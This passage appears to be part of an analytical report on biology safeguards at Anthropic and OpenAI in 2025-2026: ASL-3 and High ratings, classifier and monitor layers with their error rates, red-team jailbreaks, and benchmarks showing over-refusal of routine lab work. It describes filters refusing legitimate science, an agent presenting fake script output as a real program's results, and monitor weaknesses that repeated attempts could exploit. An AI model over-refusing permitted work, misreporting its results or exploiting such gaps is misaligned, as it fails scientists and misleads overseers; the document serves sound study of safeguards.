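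Anthropic's focus on long guidance is also why it did not aim to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. Kaplan also told Perrigo that some biological weapons might kill people without causing a pandemic, and that Anthropic was not trying to block every misuse of that sort.

The same assumption allowed Anthropic to accept imperfect filters. It expected that an effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. Someone with a single question could wait for such a day, but someone working on a project for several months would keep losing access to help. This was a forecast, and early reports were mixed. Perrigo wrote that Anthropic's reward programme had found one universal jailbreak, which the company had fixed. *Claude 4 You*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted a claim by FAR AI, a safety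 research organisation, that its testers had found a repeatable way past the filters within six hours.

ASL-3 also included measures that users wouldn't notice. Anthropic ran the slower monitors that review conversations afterwards and hired outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, employees need a second person's approval to access the weights, and limits on outgoing data are meant to make it hard to copy such large files unnoticed.

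### The promise of a very narrow set of topics

Anthropic said in the announcement that the new measures should not lead Claude to refuse questions "except on a very narrow set of topics". In the report it published alongside, it acknowledged that false positives were inevitable. The two statements are compatible, because a filter for a narrow subject can still block harmless questions close to it. But Anthropic gave no figure for how many harmless questions Opus 4 would now refuse.

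The system card reported that Opus 4 refused 0.07% of harmless prompts that touch on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.23% for Sonnet 4 and 0.45% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mowshowitz noticed that these results did not include Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards switched on, so they did not show whether the safeguards made it refuse more harmless prompts. Anthropic's general tests on harmful prompts did include that version, and the share of harmless answers rose from 98.43% to 98.76% with the safeguards on.

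Mowshowitz asked on Twitter for real examples of false positives and received a few. In one, a user had been joking with Claude about running a drug lab. In another, which he took more seriously, the filter interrupted someone reading scientific documents. He expected such blocks to be very rare except for people in certain areas of advanced biology, and perhaps chemistry or nuclear physics. A few replies to one blogger in the first days after release can't establish a rate, but the second example did come from ordinary scientific work.

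### Whether the decision could be shown wrong

A rule triggered by uncertainty is hard to check against events. If no attack happens, the safeguards may have prevented one or may never have mattered. If a later test finds no danger, someone can object that the test was too weak. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quotes a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who was puzzled about how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was only treating as if it had. A biologist whose question the filter blocked would notice no difference between the two, and could not point to any result that would oblige Anthropic to remove the filter.

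Anthropic replied that the decision was provisional. It would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. Mowshowitz thought this outcome likely and said it would mean the system was working as designed. He argued that a company that never adopts more security than it needs is not doing enough, because it can always lower its security later but may not be able to raise it in time.

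Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 on the day it released Opus 4, using largely the same tests. This is some evidence against the objection, because it shows that the rule lets some models through. It is less clear how a model that has failed could later be cleared. Opus 4 would not become less capable, so Anthropic would need a larger trial that showed less uplift, or evidence that better plans on paper do not lead to success in a laboratory. The company had funded longer studies of laboratory skills, but it did not say what result would be enough.

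Anthropic was also the only judge of whether it was following its RSP. Perrigo pointed out that the policy is voluntary and that breaking it carries no penalty beyond damage to the company's reputation. Anthropic was therefore free to loosen its requirements as well as to tighten its safeguards early. A little over a week before the release, it changed the ASL-3 security standard so that its defences no longer had to withstand an employee with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Mowshowitz thought it unjustified and wrote that the timing made it look as if the company could not have met the old standard by launch day.

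Anthropic appears never to have moved Opus 4 back to ASL-2. In August 2025 it released an update, Claude Opus 4.1. The biology section of Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* puts the tests for ruling out ASL-4 first and lists the ASL-3 tests as additional, which suggests the company had stopped trying to show that ASL-3 was unnecessary. On 5 September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) still described the safeguards as precautionary and the classifiers as limited to the Opus 4 family. Anthropic later added the classifiers to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a successor to the model it had cleared in May.

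## OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High in biology, June to August 2025

On 18 June, four weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its coming models to reach High capability in biology, though none had yet done so. The company rejected the idea that it could "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It conceded that its tests for dangerous capabilities rely on hard-to-check assumptions about how people make weapons and cannot predict real misuse with certainty.

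In the same post, OpenAI said its models would answer dual-use requests from the public, such as those on virology experiments, immunology and genetic engineering, with general insights and withhold detail that a novice could misuse. It named step-by-step instructions and help with failed laboratory work as risky. Scientists often want this kind of help from a chatbot, and OpenAI acknowledged that its default would "intentionally err on the side of caution". Like the monitor around o3, the rule did not depend on a High rating, because OpenAI had already introduced early versions of the whole plan in models below that level.

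OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke told Axios that the company needed "near perfection", with people ready to step in when the automated systems missed something. Testing for that is difficult because people who are good at breaking AI systems usually cannot judge whether a biology answer is dangerous, and biologists have little practice at breaking AI systems. OpenAI hired both and paired them for its most sophisticated tests.

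### The decision on ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, combined two earlier products: deep research, which writes long reports from many web sources, and Operator, which controls a web browser. It could also run code. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would treat the release as High in biology and chemistry, the first time it had done so for any model. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it called the decision precautionary.

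OpenAI's previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and the agent was slightly better. Each recent improvement might look minor alone, but OpenAI believed that a series of them could carry a model over the threshold. This reasoning is sensible, because a company that compares each model only with the one before could reach dangerous capabilities without ever reporting a large jump. The drawback is that the point where the company finally draws the line will look arbitrary.

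Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who could not say for sure that the agent would help a novice, but thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible." Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, described the evidence the same way.

### Scores close to o3's

OpenAI ran its main biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of the agent, which it had trained not to refuse. It usually let the model browse the web, so the model could have found some answers online instead of working them out.

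| OpenAI's test | Human score | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on five stages of making and using a biological weapon | None given | Above 20% at every stage, as was o3 with browsing |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images | Average 40% | Above the human average, but no better than earlier models |
| 108 laboratory protocols with a planted error | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Best of the models, but below both human scores |
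| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on know-how | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two human scores |

The virology test could not separate the agent from its predecessors, since even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the human average. On the protocol test, OpenAI had earlier given o3 a score of 43%, just above the median expert. The score fell below the median after OpenAI made a small correction to its method, removing more cases in which the model could have found the answer online.

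Eight people from SecureBio also tried the unguarded agent. They found it roughly equal to o3 except on tasks that require finding and combining many sources. SecureBio tested these with ten very hard questions that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On a task that required specialised design software, the agent failed to install the program, wrote its own substitute scripts and presented their output as the real program's results. After OpenAI changed something in the agent during the testing, the agent gave quick answers and scored below o3 on two other question sets.

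Seven more experts spent three to five hours each with the agent without safeguards and estimated its success rate at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, especially for graduate students and for researchers from neighbouring fields with laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skill and judgement. The agent also made errors that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. A separate group from Signature Science looked for signs of the higher Critical level and found none.

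This evidence is thin support for rating the agent High when OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier without that rating. The two were close on most measures. The best argument for the distinction is that gathering scattered information is a large part of what novices cannot do, and the agent was better at it. But OpenAI did not say in the card which result would have settled the question either way.

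### What the categories forbid

To decide what its safeguards should block, OpenAI modelled how someone might get or alter a known virus and use it as a weapon. It identified the steps that an attacker could not skip and where AI help would matter most. Like Anthropic, it concluded that an attacker would have to use the model repeatedly over weeks or months. It also guarded against experts seeking help with known threats, although its definition of High mentions only novices.

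OpenAI used this work to draw up a list of content categories. One of them, biological weaponisation, covers help that OpenAI associates with real weapons programmes and that is unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as help evading controls on dangerous material. The model must refuse to give any of this help.

High-risk dual-use biology covers any help that would meaningfully advance the design, alteration, growth or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledged that this includes work on vaccines and medicines. The model may discuss topics in this category but must never give detailed, actionable help with them.

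General explanations and overviews count as low-risk dual-use biology, which the model may provide freely. An answer does not qualify if it directly equips someone to carry out laboratory experiments.

The middle category is very wide, because its published definition depends on the kind of help and doesn't list dangerous organisms, and most of the bacteria and viruses that laboratories grow every day can copy themselves. In defining the low-risk category, OpenAI also gives genetic engineering, a routine technique in modern biology, as an example of high-risk dual-use research. OpenAI presumably has finer internal rules, since the card is a public summary, but the published categories restrict a good deal of ordinary bench work. Anthropic had promised that its filter would affect only a very narrow set of topics, and OpenAI made no such promise.

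### Three layers and their error rates

OpenAI enforces the categories in three ways. It trains the model to follow them. It also runs an automated two-stage monitor on all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer. A fast classifier passes any material about biology to a slower reasoning model, which assigns it a category and determines whether the user may see the answer. Finally, automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, look for users who seem to be pursuing a weapon. OpenAI tries to stop banned users from returning under other accounts, and may report extreme cases to the police.

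The published figures for each layer are below. Precision is the share of flagged items that the system was right to flag. OpenAI reused the agent's monitor for GPT-5 without retesting it.

| Layer | What OpenAI tested | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Prompts from biosafety PhDs trying to break the model | 87.9% safe answers | 92.1% |
| Model training | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe answers | 95.7% |
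| Topic classifier | Telling biology from other subjects | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision | Same system |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately hard cases | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision | Same system |
| Account enforcement | Two days of red-team traffic | Reviewers banned every active tester | No separate figure |

The training scores were higher than o4-mini's 77.9% and 90.5%, but they measure only how often a model avoids unsafe answers. A refusal counts as safe, so a model that refused every question would score 100%.

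The monitor's recall is well short of near-perfect. If the layers failed independently and the test scores held in real use, the model would give an unsafe answer to about 12% of the expert testers' prompts, and the two-stage monitor would miss about 20% of those. About 2.4% of the prompts, or one in 42, would then get a dangerous answer through, and someone who returned for weeks could easily send that many. Neither assumption is reliable. The test was harder than normal traffic because OpenAI included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, but a good jailbreak may defeat several layers at once. The calculation mainly shows how much OpenAI needs the account reviews, the only layer based on patterns of behaviour.

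The precision figure matters more for honest users, because it means that about a third of what the reasoning monitor flagged was harmless. OpenAI did not publish the mix of harmful and harmless items in the test, so the share of harmless items the monitor flagged is unknown. It would be about 46% if half the items were harmful, and about 15% if a quarter were. These were borderline cases, which are far more common among a virologist's questions than an average user's. OpenAI wrote that it had put high recall first and that its safeguards would "sometimes accidentally prevent safe uses of the product". The topic classifier's wrong flags matter less, because they only send a message to the second check.

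The enforcement test shows that reviewers notice people who spend two days asking about weapons. Nobody in the test was doing legitimate work, so it did not measure whether reviewers would wrongly ban a microbiologist.

OpenAI's outside testers found weaknesses before the agent's release. Sixteen people with PhDs relevant to biosafety submitted 179 conversations, of which 16 exceeded the company's risk limits. OpenAI fixed these or decided on review that the content was allowed. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks in earlier versions over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched them all. FAR.AI, which had also tested Claude Opus 4, spent 40 hours on the agent and got past some layers of its safeguards but never all of them. It judged the agent more resistant than comparable models. In 25 submissions, the PhD testers said the model had been too cautious in a safe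 conversation. OpenAI had expected this. It considered excessive refusal more likely than harmful content getting through, and counted that as a reason to accept the remaining risk.

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards in place, would help beginners. It hired contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology and gave them two one-hour quizzes on making known biological agents. They could use search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other. On one topic, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it.

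OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and found none. If the groups were independent, the published margins still allow a gain of about 15 points on the first topic and 11 on the second. The result does not show whether the agent deserved the High rating, because participants used it with its safeguards on, whereas Anthropic's planning trial had used Claude without them. OpenAI cited the quizzes as evidence that users could not extract dangerous material piece by piece over many sessions. An hour-long quiz is weak evidence of this, because OpenAI's own threat model assumes weeks or months of questions.

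### Which parts of GPT-5 count as High

GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025. In ChatGPT, a router sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High, including its "pro" setting, which uses more computing power on each question (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). It put the same monitor on the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. It did not list the fast model among those the monitor covers, so the router's choice of model may have determined whether a biology question went through the full set of checks.

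In August, OpenAI again had no definitive evidence, and this time it described the model, GPT-5, as still on the cusp of High. It gave the rating mainly for "organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable. This was a weaker claim than the one it made in July for ChatGPT agent, when it argued that small improvements might already have added up to High.

The scores give little reason to think that GPT-5 was more dangerous than o3. SecureBio ran both models through its question sets ten times.

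| SecureBio's test | Human experts | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.6% | 42.0% | 41.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 30.8% | 58.3% | 53.7% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.4% | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| World-Class Biology | Not given | 44.1% | 47.6% |

OpenAI also wrote a new test from 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and had not published in that form. GPT-5 beat o3 on it by only one percentage point, so o3 may also have deserved a High rating in April, when OpenAI judged it to be below that level. By August, OpenAI had the monitor, the reviewers and the testing in place, and the High rating seems to reflect these preparations at least as much as any change in the models.

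SecureBio also found that the released version of GPT-5 rarely refused the exam-style questions, even those on human pathogens. But it refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer practical tasks, one of which used a common method of joining pieces of DNA.

### From refusals to safe completions

Refusal training teaches a model to classify each request as allowed or forbidden, then answer fully or refuse. This works when the user's purpose is clear, but in dual-use biology it often isn't. A general answer may be harmless whoever is asking, while a detailed one could help someone who intends harm.

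OpenAI trained all the GPT-5 models with safe completions instead, a method based on judging the answer rather than the person asking. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the model first learns to reason about the written safety rules, then produces answers and receives rewards for them. Unsafe answers lose reward in proportion to how harmful they are. Useful answers gain reward, including those that help indirectly, such as by explaining what the model cannot provide and suggesting a safer route. A flat refusal is safe but receives little reward.

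Suppose the technician from the vaccine firm asks a refusal-trained model why her culture is growing poorly and how to fix it. If the model treats the question as routine, it gives her a full diagnosis, but if the microbe's name triggers a refusal, she gets only an apology. She can then explain that she makes vaccines, which may change the response.

A model trained on safe completions would probably explain in general terms why cultures fail and suggest that she compare her records with an earlier batch or ask the supplier. It would leave out specific instructions for that microbe, because these fall into the high-risk dual-use category. Explaining her job would help less, since the instructions would be just as useful to someone who had lied about theirs. The monitor would then check the answer, and should let a general one through and stop a detailed one that the model gave by mistake.

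She is better off than with a refusal, but her culture is still failing. The change also makes the burden on scientists harder to measure, because refusal rates don't include polite, vague answers.

OpenAI reported that safe completions made GPT-5 both safer and more helpful than o3. Its blind comparisons support the safety claim. Testers who had PhDs or were working towards them tried to get weapons-related help from both models, and rated GPT-5 safer in 60% of comparisons, plus or minus about seven points. For helpfulness, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* cites human and automated ratings averaged across many kinds of request, which do not show whether a virologist would find GPT-5 more helpful.

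### What developers and users see

GPT-5 was the first High model that OpenAI offered through its API, the service that lets other companies build its models into their own products. OpenAI often cannot see who is using a model through the API. For example, a laboratory software firm might send questions from a thousand scientists through one account.

According to its guide for developers, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels receives an error and a warning email. If those requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5.

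To avoid this, OpenAI recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier", a code for each end user that doesn't reveal a name. OpenAI can then delay one person's answers while it checks them, or block that person without affecting others. The identifier is optional, but in the GPT-5 card OpenAI reserved the right to withdraw access from a developer who declines to use it after repeated harmful requests. OpenAI still screens answers for customers whose contracts prevent it from storing their data. A mistaken block could be serious for that user, because OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". It directs life scientists who need fuller answers to its special access programme.

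OpenAI gives ordinary users a gentler explanation in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, which says that an answer may take longer or may not appear, and that a check does not by itself mean they have broken the rules. It advises biologists to narrow the request, focus on safety, prevention or analysis, and leave out procedural detail. The advice is little use to someone whose question is about the procedure. Users can report a repeated mistake to OpenAI support with the time, the model and a short description of the task.

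By mid-2026, a researcher's risky-looking requests could also slow down work unrelated to biology. OpenAI warned in an earlier version of the help page that many such requests could temporarily trigger checks on everything an account sent to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. The checks could carry over between ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

### Reactions and later ratings

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, welcomed the agent's rating in *Risky Business*, calling it a "significant step". The praise is partly fair, because no rule required OpenAI to choose High, and by doing so it accepted that its product would be safe to sell only if the safeguards worked.

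The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarizes a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report on what happened after GPT-5's release. Employees kept finding problematic answers, and hundreds of users asked about biological weapons or poisons. Some received step-by-step guides that staff thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, which the law does not require it to do. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not say "no" too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. According to Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*, the systems stopped most of the requests. Neither account establishes how much the answers would have helped anyone, but the accounts are hard to reconcile with the claim in both system cards that users "cannot cause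 severe harm" through the routes OpenAI had considered.

The Decoder also repeats the Journal's report that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, but OpenAI's public documents do not reflect this. When the company added material to the GPT-5 card in April 2026, it left the High rating in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, describes the model's safety measures as similar to those for earlier models in the series, which suggests that the biological safeguards continued. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating in any field to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Path to Astra* attributes the rating to cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biology and no distinct step up. An early version with the separate classifiers switched off rarely refused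 one set of dangerous requests, and OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it. The versions with full safeguards refused those requests throughout. OpenAI therefore still runs biological classifiers on its newest model, as it would for one it treats as High, and nothing it has published places any model at Critical in biology.

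## What life scientists were refused, summer 2025 to spring 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their new safeguards to stop some harmless work, and within months people who said they worked in laboratories were complaining on public forums. Evidence from this first year is limited because most complainants used pseudonyms, named no employer and described one or two exchanges. Their posts show what kinds of questions were refused but not how often. The broadest measurements date from the spring and summer of 2026.

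### A refused sequencing protocol

An early case appears in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Terms of use and Usage policies for scientific protocols*, from October 2025 or earlier. A user listed their laboratory equipment, including two DNA sequencers and an enzyme for copying DNA, and asked ChatGPT for the best protocol to recover as much of a sample's own DNA as possible. ChatGPT replied, "We've limited access to this content for safety reasons." A shorter version of the question got the same reply. The user said that the rival chatbots they were also trying all explained experiments step by step. Three other people reported the same problem, and one called the model impossible to use "for 99% of what I need". The thread closed without an answer from OpenAI.

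The question did not clearly belong to any of OpenAI's published categories. Sequencing reads DNA and does not grow or alter an organism, so a sequencing protocol should fall outside high-risk dual-use biology. But a protocol is also too practical for the low-risk category, and a monitor tuned for high recall could easily classify it as high-risk.

The sequencing user described a similar block a year later in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. By July 2026 csernab, in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, was reporting blocks on debugging code, searching for papers and summarising results.

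### The classifiers reach cheaper Claude models

Until September 2025, Anthropic used its classifiers only on its most expensive models, the Opus 4 series. That month it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, which extended the classifiers to the cheaper Sonnet line and presumably to many more people. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had classifiers too.

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* listed several options for blocked users. They could reword the message and explain their legitimate purpose, send feedback, or continue the conversation with Sonnet 4, which had no classifiers. Anthropic also suggested leaving biology and chemistry out of requests that did not need them. This might help a programmer whose data happened to mention a virus, but a biologist cannot follow the advice. Researchers who needed fuller access had to ask the support team about an exemption. Anthropic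 recommended that developers write software to detect blocks, automatically resend the requests to Sonnet 4, and keep a log to look for patterns in the false positives.

The switch to Sonnet 4 made a block less disruptive because the user still got an answer, though from a weaker model. Anthropic could offer it because it had judged in May 2025 that Sonnet 4 was too weak to need ASL-3. How much the scientist lost depended on how much better the newer model was at the task, and that difference grew with each release. In May 2026 the notices on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still directed blocked users to Sonnet 4, by then a year old.

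Neither help page gives a false-positive rate or the amount by which it had fallen. Anthropic reported an 87% reduction for its redesigned classifiers, but this was relative to the January 2025 prototype, so it is of little use for judging the change from one release to the next.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and a question about a vaccine

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*). About three weeks later, AI Productivity's *Opus 4.7 Classifiers Are Silently Terminating Biology and Cybersecurity Conversations* described how the model's filters kept ending conversations with biology educators, virologists and security researchers, even about general biology. According to the article, Sonnet 4.6 handled the same material without trouble. The article is unsigned and doesn't name or quote any users, so on its own it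 is weak evidence.

In a May 2026 post on the forum Hacker News, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, pell reported that Opus 4.7 paused the chat when asked how it would develop a vaccine against hantavirus, which people catch from rodents. According to the on-screen notice, the model had "additional safety measures that occasionally pause normal, safe chats". In a new session, pell could ask about the virus itself, but a question about a vaccine triggered the pause again. Another commenter got the same result with a question about one particular strain.

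Anthropic had written that Sonnet 4.5's filters were not meant to block general scientific discussion or educational content, which seems to include a one-sentence question about how one might develop a vaccine. That question was blocked while general questions about a virus were not, perhaps because vaccine development shares some of its early steps with the work the classifier is meant to stop.

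The Hacker News thread also contradicts AI Productivity on two points. The article claimed that conversations stopped with no refusal message, but pell received an explanation and an offer to continue with Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.6 was also affected, according to a commenter who reported that it had paused a request to predict the spread of hantavirus in the United States. Neither pell nor that commenter claimed to be a biologist.

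AI Productivity wrote that Anthropic had not publicly addressed the complaints by early May, though Anthropic did write in the notice that it was working to reduce such pauses. Staff at Cursor, a code editor that offers Claude, told a customer in *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* that the errors came from Anthropic and that Opus 4.7's filters were noticeably stricter than those of Opus 4.6. The customer had complained about programming, so the tightening may not have been limited to biology.

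### What researchers measured

Complaints alone cannot show whether Opus 4.7 was refusing more harmless biology or its users were just more vocal. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RefusalBench* with 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Each set repeats the same task with three target proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one that is either a toxin or from an organism under the strictest controls. One harmless prompt, for example, is to design a protein that binds to EGFR, a target of cancer drugs. In May 2026 the researchers put all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, and had three other AI models classify the replies.

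The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the prompts. A model's company predicted its refusals, but its country of origin did not. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than elsewhere. By that estimate, if another company's model refused 10% of the prompts, an Anthropic model would refuse about 70%. The test included only four Anthropic models, so the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 90%. The judges assigned the same reason to 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals. Weidener and colleagues took this as a sign that the service was returning stock responses and the model was not reasoning about each prompt.

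Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J to measure how well models' refusals targeted dangerous prompts. Here, the statistic is roughly the share of high-risk prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in overall refusals.

Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching the high-risk prompts, so the drop must have come from refusing more harmless ones. This is the best evidence that the spring complaints reflected a real change. On a subset of the harmless prompts, Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% and Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Both accounts of Sonnet 4.6 could therefore be right, since it refused far fewer harmless prompts than Opus 4.7 but still refused many.

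These rates apply to protein design requests made through the companies' developer services, and most biologists ask about other things. The authors all work for one company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and began the study after running into uneven refusals themselves.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of biology and gave the models whole tasks with data files attached. Fourteen specialists adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and invented 46 requests that conceal a danger. The researchers ran each task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use files and tools. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the dangerous ones. Claude's Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both.

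Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than dangerous work. This was partly because of the study's design, in which specialists kept alarming words out of the dangerous requests while the routine ones were full of terms such as "pathogen". The result is good evidence that the filters react to wording, but it does not mean that a typical attacker is refused less often than a typical scientist. The difference also widened across at least the first three of the four biosafety levels, which grade the precautions a laboratory needs for an organism. Scientists who work with riskier organisms are therefore likely to lose the most.

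Most of the refusals came from the companies' filters before the model had processed the task. For GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues recognised OpenAI's filter by the sentence it displays. The sequencing user saw the same sentence in 2025, so that user had probably run into the filter and not a trained refusal.

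A blocked request disrupts a long automated task more than a chat, because it may cause the whole task to fail. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier protein-design test in which three of six leading models refused every task.

Wintermute and colleagues claim only that scientific journals had published the methods in their routine tasks, not that the tasks are perfectly safe. They restrict access to the full set of tasks, which limits outside checks. Several of them work for LatchBio, the biotechnology software company whose platform ran the tests.

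The two studies also differ on what counts as a mistake. In one of Wintermute and colleagues' routine tasks, the model must design peptides (short chains of amino acids) that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. Weidener and colleagues put a very similar task, designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, in their highest-risk group, where refusing improves a model's score. They sorted prompts by target, without considering whether the product would protect people. The same cautious reply could therefore raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on the other.

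The problem was much smaller for textbook questions. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biomedical questions to two earlier Claude models, GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which was released in June 2026 with far broader blocking. Fable 5 refused at least 8% of every set, but the older models showed no such pattern. SecureBio had also found that GPT-5 rarely refused exam-style questions, although it declined all of SecureBio's longer practical tasks. Before June 2026, then, the safeguards seem to have interfered mostly when scientists wanted help doing an experiment or designing something.

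Over-refusal predates the new classifiers. Weidener and colleagues cite an older test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of questions about controlled substances, while a model from the French company Mistral tried to answer all of them. *BioTIER* (2026), another biology benchmark, cites a general test of 32 models in which those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

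### Why a stated profession does not settle the matter

In the design that Anthropic has published, the input classifier reads the conversation, so it sees a user's stated profession and earlier messages before it decides, contrary to what AI Productivity argued. But it cannot check a claim such as "I work on vaccines", and it learns from examples that Anthropic labels by subject, regardless of who is asking. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from August 2026, describes the classifiers as detecting when the model "is asked to perform a safeguarded biology task".

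Explaining a request can still help if the filter has misidentified its subject, for instance by classifying a harmless string of code as a hidden message. It should help much less if the filter has identified the subject correctly and the only doubt is about the person asking. Weidener and colleagues found some evidence for this when they reran 36 prompts with four other versions of the opening instructions that tell a model its role. Refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models they tried, and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three models.

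A developer could train a classifier to trust stated credentials, but they would soon lose their value as evidence. Suppose that half of honest researchers mention their job and only a tenth of attackers claim to have one. Mentioning a job then cuts the odds that a request comes from an attacker to a fifth. Once word spreads that the claim unlocks answers, every attacker will make it. If half of honest researchers still don't mention their job, a stated job will double the odds that the request comes from an attacker.

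One commenter in the hantavirus thread defended the pauses on similar grounds, writing that nobody could reliably tell an amateur disease researcher from a home-grown bioterrorist "without an interview". The access programmes for vetted researchers do something like this by checking outside the chat who applicants are.

A user's real job does not reveal their purpose. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, from September 2026, points out that a legitimate scientist and someone pursuing a weapon could ask many of the same questions. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers and institutions it had blocked, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, so outsiders cannot judge whether its suspicions were right. If the suspicions were right, some of the people the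 safeguards are meant to stop could have given their real job titles.

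## Whether the risk was real: trials and arguments, 2025 to 2026

Blocking biologists' questions is justified only if chatbots can help untrained people build a weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI had little direct evidence of that when they tightened their safeguards in 2025. They had quizzes, expert opinion and Anthropic's small planning trial, but no sizeable study of novices using chatbots in a laboratory. The largest public study of that kind came out in February 2026. Its results made a very large effect unlikely but did not rule out a modest one, and the models it tested were already out of date.

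### What the companies' own tests measured

In June 2025 Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the biology tests that eight AI developers had published. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions marked automatically, made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Leading models had already matched or beaten human experts on most of the public benchmarks.

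Ho and Berg gave the most weight to the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), because its questions draw on practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. They gave less weight to WMDP, where many questions resemble a science quiz. They also gave less to a part of LAB-Bench where the model has to spot an error planted in a published protocol, since a real attacker could look up the correct version. Like Anthropic, they considered a high score on such tests ambiguous, because questions can't test much of what laboratory work involves.

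The companies' private tests might have filled the gap, but Ho and Berg found the descriptions so thin that they could do little but trust the results. They accepted that some secrecy keeps dangerous detail from spreading, but doubted that this explained all of it, since a company could safely publish, for example, the range of possible scores. They also pointed out that developers have a reason to test lightly, because a worrying result brings delays.

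Sceptics of the risk argue that weapons work requires hands-on skill that nobody learns from text, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Ho and Berg agreed that the existing tests barely assessed either obstacle. They still concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests made the danger plausible and nothing ruled it out. By the same reasoning, other models probably deserved similar treatment. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly comparable in capability to Claude Opus 4, yet OpenAI had rated o4-mini below High a month before Anthropic acted.

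### Anthropic's defence of its precaution

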